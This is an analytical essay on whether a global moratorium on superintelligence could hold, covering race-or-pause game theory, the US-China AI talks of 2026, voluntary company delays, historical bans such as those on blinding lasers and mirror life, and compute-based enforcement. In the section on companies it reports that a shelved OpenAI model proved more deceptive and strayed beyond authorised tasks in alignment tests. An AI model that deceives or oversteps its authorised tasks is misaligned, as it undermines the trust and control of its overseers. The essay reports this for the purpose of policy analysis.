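This example illustrates the reasoning with simpler numbers and is not a result from the paper. Two equal states compete, and each chooses whether to race or pause. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. A racer's victory ends in catastrophe 15% of the time, in which case both states lose C, while a pauser's victory is always safe.

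If both states pause, each has an average payoff of 0.5. If only one races, its average payoff is 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), because it wins 90% of the time and 85% of those wins are safe. The same method gives the other average payoffs.

| The state's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 10 | Payoff if C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.63 | −0.59 | −3.29 |
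| Pause | Race | −0.04 | −1.25 | −3.95 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −1.08 | −4.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both states race and get 0.28, although both would have got 0.50 by pausing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 10, a state does best by copying its rival, which makes it a trust dilemma. When C is 30, each state does better by pausing, even if its rival races. Joint racing is the only stable outcome when C is below about 2. Between about 2 and about 22, joint racing and joint pausing are both stable, and above that range each state pauses whatever the other does.

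A C of 2 means that going from defeat to catastrophe is twice as bad as going from victory to defeat. A leader who thinks extinction is vastly worse than living in a world the rival dominates has a C well above 2. A leader who would rather have everyone die than see the rival win has a C below zero.

When C is between 2 and 22, a more frightened state needs less trust in its rival to justify pausing. If C is 2, a state should pause only if it is about 98% sure that its rival will. If C is 3, 67% is enough, and if C is 10, 14% is enough. Two governments that badly distrust each other might therefore still pause if both were frightened enough.

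### The thresholds in general

The appendix to the paper gives the thresholds for any two states. Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, s the chance that a racer's victory is safe (0.85 here), and σ the technological uncertainty. The boost from racing is B = (1 − s)/σ. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × q − 1

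and it prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e<sup>B</sup> − 1) × q − 1

The capability gap, Δ, determines q. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>), so q is this probability for the laggard and one minus this probability for the leader. For equal states, q is one half. The table applies the formulas to equal states in the simplified case and in the three settings that Roussel and colleagues charted.

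| Setting | Racer's chance of beating a pauser | Pauses with its rival if C is above | Pauses alone if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified case | 90% | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Pausing is easier when rivals are less sure that a sprint would succeed, or when the winner would gain less. Confident claims that superintelligence is close and will decide who rules the world therefore make a race more likely, even if the speaker means them as a warning.

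A clear lead can also help both states pause. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Below a C of about 1.4, both race. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6, both pause without having to trust each other, because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. Equally matched states would still need to trust each other until C reached 8.9.

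In practice, the outcome depends on how high governments believe C is. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. They conclude that a moratorium may be closer to serving states' interests than people commonly assume. This evidence is one-sided. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order, and signing a declaration is easy for a government. One of the paper's authors is Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for a moratorium. This may have influenced the paper's reading of the trend, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

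### What the model assumes

Both the paper's model and the simplified case assume a successful moratorium, in which a pause removes the whole danger and one side then wins safely. Under a permanent ban, no side would win. If each state valued the ban no more than losing, the threshold for keeping to it in the simplified case would rise from about 2 to 5.7. A moratorium that ends in superintelligence should therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent ban, at least if the participants believe that safety research will succeed.

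#### Two players

Roussel and colleagues limit the model to two states because few places have the necessary computing power and talent. They expect more players to make a pause harder. If a state has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is only 59%. In the simplified case with C at 3, that is below the 67% needed, whereas a single rival with a 90% chance would be above it. A real six-player game would have different payoffs, but a pause would still be harder than with two players.

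A state also does not choose as one person would. The paper mentions that America's four-year presidential elections can give a president reasons to act against the country's long-term interest. A president might accept a risk of catastrophe in ten years to avoid being the one who let China get ahead before the next election.

#### Shared beliefs about the risk

The model gives both states the same estimate of the danger. The thresholds in the simplified case are very sensitive to that estimate.

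| Chance that a racer's victory ends in catastrophe | Pauses with its rival if C is above | Pauses alone if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 | 395 |
| 5% | 7.9 | 75 |
| 15% | 2.0 | 21.7 |

Suppose C is 5 for both states, but one puts the risk at 15% and the other at 5%. The more worried state would be willing to join a pause. The less worried state would race even if its rival paused, and the more worried state, seeing this, would race too. A joint pause therefore requires even the less worried government to see enough risk to join, however worried the other is.

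American and Chinese views do seem to differ. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, a chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. Trump's "hoax" remark in September suggests that he was not very worried either. If both governments think the danger is slight, they could still race despite agreeing about it.

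#### Pauses that the other side can check

In the model, the states choose once and at the same time, so neither can catch the other cheating and respond. In reality, a state that detects cheating early can resume its own work, which reduces the gain from cheating. If a cheating state in the simplified case has a 50% chance of being caught in time, after which both states race on equal terms, the lower threshold falls from about 2 to 0.7. Even imperfect inspection can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, though how states could inspect each other's AI projects is a difficult question.

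Roussel and colleagues report that in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. A state that learns its rival is just ahead may skimp on safety to catch up. Inspectors would therefore do best to reveal whether a country was keeping to the pause, but not how close it had been to superintelligence.

Another problem with the single choice is that the model stops when one state succeeds. A defeated state might go on to build its own superintelligence, creating a new risk of catastrophe. This would make winning the race less valuable, since even a cautious winner could be harmed if the loser rushed.

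### The objection about China

The American Enterprise Institute warned, in a piece by James Pethokoukis, that an American moratorium would benefit China. Roussel and colleagues report that its example was the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Pethokoukis returned to the subject in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), where he asked readers to imagine learning in late 2022 that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful new AI system. ITIF (2026) made a similar argument against the Sanders-Casar bill, writing that China would not stop simply because the United States did.

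Some supporters of a ban agree that rivalry would undermine a ban in one country. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls a purely American ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament" and warns that even stopping every American company would not be enough, since Alibaba and others could continue. ControlAI concludes that other countries must stop too, whereas the American Enterprise Institute concludes that America should not stop. Alibaba's ability to continue is consistent with both conclusions. Which is wiser depends on whether China would accept a joint ban, and the plans of one Chinese company are poor evidence about that.

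Alibaba's planned spending is also small compared with that of American companies. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, notes that the $53 billion covers three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in a single year, about 37 times Alibaba's yearly average. Brookings adds that American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to computing power and that China is pursuing a different approach to AI, although some of its companies talk about AGI. If Chinese leaders care more about spreading AI through their economy than about superintelligence, they would give up less by agreeing to a ban, but they might also see less reason for one.

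The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten) that safety policy would affect the race too little to matter. This is plausible for testing rules that delay a company by a few weeks, but not for a long ban. If the American lead were nine months, a six-week delay would use up about 15% of it. A twenty-year ban would use up all of it unless China also stopped or could not get the chips it needed.

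The United States has some control over the chips China can buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that China's chip industry was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In principle, an American government could pause its own companies while slowing China's. Chinese leaders who already suspect that the safety argument is a way to hold their country back would probably take this as confirmation, which would make a joint pause harder to negotiate.

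### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI several times in 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that an earlier round, at the leaders' May meeting in Beijing, ended with nothing signed.

During President Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The governments then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likened the channel to a nuclear hotline. The two countries published nearly identical accounts, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all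 AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

A hotline between China and the United States doesn't limit what either country may build, but it could make a later pause easier. If a Chinese AI system broke into an American network, Chinese officials could use the hotline to explain what had happened before the Americans took it for an attack. In a trust dilemma, each exchange that goes well gives both sides some reason to expect the next agreement to hold.

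Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's call is only weak evidence that China would accept a ban, because a country that is behind benefits when its rival slows down, whether or not it means to slow down itself. An offer to stop a particular Chinese project or admit inspectors would have been stronger evidence.

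The next day, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Even if both countries kept to it, they could keep building more powerful systems, as long as a person gave the order to attack.

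Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Earlier that week, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. So the two countries were willing to agree on how to use AI in war while still competing to build it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

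### Companies that held back

In the autumn of 2026, two leading companies voluntarily slowed down for a short time. According to the competition argument, no company would do this, because companies, like states, have rivals.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The company gave up some sales and publicity, but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

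In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on 30 November. To improve security and alignment, Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

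Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The small effect is not very surprising, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and its competitors did not stop. The delay may still be more valuable than the forecast suggests if it makes Anthropic's next model safer or encourages others to follow.

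These cases count against the strongest form of the competition argument, that nobody ever gives up an advantage. They are weaker evidence on whether companies would accept a ban. Each company chose its own terms, expected to resume soon, and could withstand a short delay because it was among the leaders. A company that stopped for ten years would lose its customers and researchers.

Rivalry for staff may sometimes make companies more cautious. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI are both under pressure from employees who reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. If enough researchers refused to work for reckless companies, caution would help a company compete. But employees who leave one laboratory can join a less careful one, or be replaced by people who worry less.

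Unlike rival states, companies in the same country are subject to a government that can punish them. If the two states in the simplified case are replaced by two American companies, with C at 1, each races because it gains by doing so whatever the other does, by at most 0.31. A fine worth more than 0.31 that was sure to be imposed would make pausing the better choice for both, and both would end up better off than if they had raced. A company might therefore sincerely ask Congress for a law requiring it to stop, yet keep building until the law passed.

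## What past attempts to stop technologies show

People have not built many technologies that looked useful and feasible, so rivalry does not always defeat restraint. Two researchers have collected such cases to find out whether AI could be another.

### Two collections of cases

The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. His introduction to the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), reports that states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. It also describes a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned but never built, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed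 them.

Jeffrey Heninger, working for the research group AI Impacts, studied only three cases, but in more detail. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test than Maas does. It counts a case only if someone had good reason to expect a large gain from the technology but held back because of the harm it would do to others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what restraint cost.

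| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition and accidents |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards risk blame for harm but gain little credit for benefits |

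Geoengineering here means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In a challenge trial, researchers infect vaccinated volunteers on purpose, which is much faster than waiting for them to catch the disease.

According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the biggest doubt about these cases is who would have received the money. Vaccines that arrived two months earlier would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from them. Any one company or government may therefore have been far less tempted than the table suggests.

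Heninger argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that heavy regulation can stop one field while the rest of society carries on. His example is nuclear power in America, where regulators made new plants so expensive that none were built from 1978 until 2023, while other industries kept growing. He suggests that someone told in 1978 that this would happen might have expected the cause to be a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Heninger thinks regulation could stop AI in the same way.

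Neither collection can show how often societies hold back. Maas looked for cases of restraint, and AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking other people and choosing promising examples. Nobody counted the times people were tempted and went ahead. If people have been tempted 1,000 times in history, 160 cases of restraint would be a rate of 16%, but if they have been tempted 100,000 times, the rate would be 0.16%.

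Maas argues that lists of abandoned technologies are probably too short. People remember terrible new weapons better than weapons that nobody built, which may not be recorded at all. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. This is a fair point, but it is hard to know how many cases are missing.

The motives are uncertain too. Some of Maas's cases reflect fear of the technology, and others reflect cost, bureaucratic infighting or, as with the sawmills, a mistake. The most relevant cases for forecasting whether fear could stop AI are those in which fear stopped a technology.

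### Bans that came before the harm

#### Blinding lasers

In 1995 governments adopted a treaty against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used one in combat. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, called it by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. Twenty years after its adoption, no party had violated it and no state had used such a weapon in armed conflict.

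The treaty on blinding laser weapons restricts armies very little. It covers only lasers meant "to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", as quoted in Vice's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons*. Soldiers may still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily or to kill.

An 1899 ban on projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas failed to prevent gas warfare in the First World War. The ban did not mention canisters, which Germany used to release gas. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, conclude that bans on new weapons work better when they refer to a weapon's purpose, because nobody can predict the technical details. By that standard, the compute thresholds in current AI proposals are a weak point.

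#### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within days, and dozens of countries later outlawed cloning to produce babies. Almost every government opposed the practice, but a worldwide treaty failed because governments could not agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

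Nobody has shown convincingly that a cloned child exists, but the ban on human cloning has not faced much pressure. Few people want a clone, and trying the method on people would have been reckless, since Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. It is therefore hard to say how much of the restraint comes from the law.

#### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. Many countries banned it before anyone had a practical way to do it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

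The restraint has held since then, but commercial interest has grown. In 2025 the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced plans to work on editing embryos. Preventive, which had raised about $30 million, said it would first study whether editing could be made safe. American law prevents regulators from considering an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so a company that wanted to try this soon would have to do it in another country.

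#### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things are either left- or right-handed, like gloves. Mirror life would be built from the opposite versions. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), an international group of scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The bacteria might also spread widely because they would have few natural predators.

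The group called for a moratorium even though mirror life was not yet feasible and, according to some scientists, was more than ten years away (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Some members had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it. *Danger in the mirror*, published in The Biologist, reports that they believe nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

Support for halting the creation of mirror cells grew quickly. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the danger. Ecoticias reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating the cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work to create mirror organisms. These steps are voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests negotiating a code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders, which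 could prepare the way for stronger government action. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes a precedent in virus research, where scientists paused their own work and US government policies followed.

Mirror life is probably the best example of people stopping something dangerous before it exists. It has also been easy to give up, because no company sells it and no army relies on it. Agreeing on restrictions is harder when the research is useful. Mirror-image molecules could make good medicines, and by September 2025 scientists were disputing in *Nature* how much of the research on them to restrict, as *Mirror Life* (2025) reports.

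#### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and they ruled out the most dangerous ones for the time being. The guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide, according to the think tank ORF Middle East.

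The National Institutes of Health issued its rules for recombinant DNA research in 1976 and began relaxing them within about three years. By 1982, American patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, loosened its restrictions faster. It halted the riskier experiments in 1976 and allowed them under local safety rules early the next year.

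Supporters of a moratorium on AI could fairly call Asilomar a success, because scientists paused their work, learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared, and resumed it. But the evidence of safety arrived at about the same time as the prospect of profitable drugs, so it is hard to know which did more to loosen the rules. With AI, the profits have come before the evidence of safety.

### Bans that came during or after use

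#### Nuclear power in the United States

No American law bans nuclear power, but federal regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. The first of those approved in 2012 began commercial operation in 2023. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build, which fits the definition of a de facto ban. Utilities also built fewer reactors because electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected after the 1973 oil crisis, and because high interest rates made any large project expensive.

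Accidents helped turn the public against nuclear power. AI Impacts notes that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them. This gives some reason to doubt that the response to an AI disaster would be weak, because the public can react to an accident much more strongly than experts think it deserves.

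A de facto ban can sustain itself. Builders normally learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it, but American companies built too few nuclear reactors to learn how to cut costs. Nuclear power stayed expensive, which discouraged companies from building more reactors. A de facto ban on AI might not sustain itself this way, because a laboratory may be able to improve a dangerous system without selling it.

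The American halt was also only partial. Companies finished many of the reactors they had already started, and nuclear plants still supply almost a fifth of the country's electricity. France kept building reactors. Heninger argues that American rules held back nuclear research worldwide, on the grounds that countries still build designs from before 1970. That seems too strong, because the reactors that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 use a design that regulators first certified in the 2000s, though it is a version of a reactor type from the 1950s.

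#### Biological weapons

Japan used biological weapons in China before and during the Second World War, and several other countries developed their own. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, after concluding that the weapons were of limited military use. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it had no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

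The treaty still did some good. No country now openly has a biological weapons programme, and the taboo against using such weapons is strong. But anyone who judged restraint by signatures in 1975 would have wrongly included the Soviet Union. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) makes a similar mistake when it lists biological weapons "since approximately the 1940s" among technologies that people invented but never deployed, or never used to their potential. This is true of their use in war, but it leaves out the Soviet programme to develop them, which was one of the largest ever.

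#### The atomic bomb

In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. Under this proposal, the Baruch Plan, America would give up its bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what scholars have learned from this failure. Some point out that a frightening new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, even if most of them fail. Others note that rivals will consider a plan unfair if it locks in one country's lead. The Baruch Plan would have left America as the only country that knew how to build a bomb. An AI ban proposed by the leading country would look similarly unfair to the country behind it.

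### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person's approval. The campaign against such weapons is the closest precedent for a ban on advanced artificial minds, because it concerns AI and faces opposition from some of the same powerful states. The weapons also depend largely on software, so outsiders who inspect one may not be able to tell what it can do on its own.

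In November 2013 the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers, agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons. When experts met in May 2014, only a few states called for an outright ban. By November 2026, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), around 100 countries, the UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules.

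Countries at UN talks on AI killer robots reached a compromise in Geneva on 21 November. They will try to write new rules by 2028, but have not decided whether the rules will be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiating rules immediately. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Activists say that armed drones have already attacked targets independently in a few conflicts, though this is not yet widespread.

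The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Even if each member independently had a 99% chance of agreeing to a text, the chance of them all agreeing would be only about 28%. Some observers therefore want to negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 ban on landmines did. Horowitz and Macdonald argue that many of the factors that helped that campaign succeed are different for autonomous weapons. The landmine treaty also never included the United States, Russia or China, and in 2025 five of Russia's neighbours began to leave it because they feared an invasion.

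A landmine treaty might still do some good without the major powers, because every country that gives up landmines saves some lives. A treaty against superintelligence would do much less if the countries able to build it didn't join.

The success of the new rules may depend less on whether they are binding, which campaigners care a great deal about, than on whether the main producers want them. Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal status has had little or no effect on its success. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union held back from neutron bombs without a formal agreement. They argue that a state usually holds back because of its own sense of what is acceptable or because it fears an enemy will respond in kind.

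### Crootof's conditions for a successful ban

Crootof (2015) compared nine kinds of weapons and warfare, from crossbows to blinding lasers, and identified eight traits that seem to help a ban succeed. Crootof later combined these with the findings of another legal scholar, Sean Watts, to make a list of twelve. Blinding lasers had many of these traits, but autonomous weapons had only one, a strong public campaign against them.

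The list was designed for weapons, but most of it applies to advanced AI. The scores below are for a ban on building superintelligence, as of December 2026.

| Condition that helps a ban | Score for advanced AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is ineffective | Against | It could be extremely valuable in war and business |
| Other means can achieve the same thing | Mixed | Weaker AI could supply many of the benefits, but perhaps not the same military advantage |
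| It is familiar and its effects are well understood | Against | Nobody has built one |
| Earlier rules cover something similar | Mixed | The EU regulates advanced models, but no treaty limits how powerful they may be |
| It is unlikely to disrupt society or the balance of power | Against | Supporters and critics both expect it to |
| Armed forces do not yet depend on it | Mixed | They use weaker AI |
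| It causes needless injury by medical standards | Not applicable | This condition is about wounds |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | In favour | An uncontrolled system could harm everyone |
| It alarms the public and inspires activism | In favour | Most Americans oppose building it, and campaigns are active in several countries |
| Enough states are committed to a ban | Against | Neither the United States nor China has offered to stop |
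| The ban is clear and narrow | Against | The main American bill covers abilities that existing AI has |
| Others can identify violations | Mixed | Large data centres are visible, but what happens inside them is not |

Two conditions favour a ban on advanced artificial minds, five count against it, four are mixed and one doesn't apply. These results are better than those for autonomous weapons in 2015, but much worse than those for blinding lasers.

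Scharre and Lamberth note that Crootof and Watts both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important of these conditions, since states rarely give up a weapon that helps them win. Public alarm matters less. Campaigners have opposed nuclear weapons for decades, and almost everyone agrees that the weapons are indiscriminate, yet the nuclear powers have kept them.

The score for effectiveness depends on whether people believe they could control a superintelligence. America gave up biological weapons partly because generals could not rely on them. If governments came to think that a superintelligence would escape its owner's control, they would have to regard it as a danger to themselves as well as to their enemies, and effectiveness, the most important condition, would favour a ban. It counts heavily against a ban if they think their own engineers can control the system.

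Another reason for caution is that, with eight traits and only nine kinds of weapons and warfare, a scholar can find some combination that explains nearly every outcome, even if several traits make no difference. Predicting later cases is a better test of the list. In 2015 Crootof predicted that states were unlikely to agree to ban autonomous weapons, and eleven years later they still have not. But that is only one correct prediction, and a sceptic about arms control could have made it without the list.

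### Whether AI resembles the technologies people stopped

The main reason to expect AI to be different is that companies already make so much money from it. Nobody had built a large business on human cloning, mirror bacteria or blinding lasers when governments or scientists turned against them. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at least ten times what AI Impacts thinks some countries lose each year by restricting nuclear power. Even that comparison understates how hard an AI ban would be, because the nuclear loss is spread across society, and a company will lobby much harder for its own revenue than for a shared benefit like cleaner air.

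Maas, who is sympathetic to restraint, also thinks AI lacks much of what helped people stop technologies in the past. Projects were easier to abandon when they needed many years of work and would earn nothing along the way. A nuclear-powered aircraft is useless until it flies, whereas revenue from each new AI model can fund part of the next. It also helped when a single institution controlled a technology and could cancel it, or when the public disliked it. Public dislike of AI has become much more visible since Maas wrote in 2022, but AI can still earn money as it develops, and no single institution controls it.

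The best argument that advanced AI would be easier to stop is that it comes from very few places. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, using equipment from a handful of suppliers. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. By contrast, He Jiankui needed only a laboratory and a fertility clinic, and the Soviet Union could hide weapons research in an apparent medical industry.

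In this respect AI resembles nuclear technology more than biology. Few countries would have to agree at first, which also helps. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the United States and the Soviet Union made several complicated arms treaties work for a time despite their hostility, partly because only two parties had to accept them.

But while anyone can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that AI may need closer monitoring than other technologies because its equipment has so many harmless uses.

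AI may also become less visible over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low estimate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years, if it ran for the same length of time. At the high estimate, it would need that few in little more than a year. A finished model needs only a few chips to run.

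Another feature of AI that favours restraint is that superintelligence would threaten its own makers too. Any who believe in the danger therefore have a selfish reason to stop as well as a moral one. AI Impacts deliberately chose cases in which the harm would fall on somebody other than the decision-maker. For example, an oil company that cooled the planet might profit while farmers elsewhere lost their rain.

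A reader of Heninger's essay objected that historical analogies cannot account for unprecedented changes, such as the far cheaper surveillance that AI could soon bring. Cheaper surveillance might let governments enforce rules that their predecessors could not, so past cases may make enforcement look harder than it would be. But rivalry over AI may also be stronger than past cases suggest, because no earlier technology was expected to automate the invention of new ones.

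The past cases are least reassuring about whether a ban would work well enough. With most technologies, a partly successful ban still prevents much of the harm. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants has roughly half as much nuclear waste, and a gene-editing ban that one scientist breaks still protects nearly every child. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a ban as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough. He Jiankui's experiment produced three gene-edited children before the authorities stopped him, and if he had been building a superintelligence instead, even one success might have endangered everyone.

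## Whether a ban could be enforced and for how long

If a single violator could defeat a ban on superintelligence, enforcers would have to catch nearly everyone who tries to build it. Supporters have therefore looked for something that every developer of very powerful AI needs and few can hide, and most have settled on compute.

Developers can calculate a training run's compute in advance, but not a model's abilities, and very few companies supply the chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. China's own supply chain is growing but remains an exception to this concentration.

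Large numbers of chips are also easy to notice, because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think that a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Enforcement is therefore fairly promising while dangerous AI needs tens of thousands of chips, but much less so if it ever needs only a few hundred.

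### The draft agreement, step by step

The draft treaty of November 2025 puts the United States and China in charge. They would form an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed, and a technical body would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint halt that the two countries did not enforce elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

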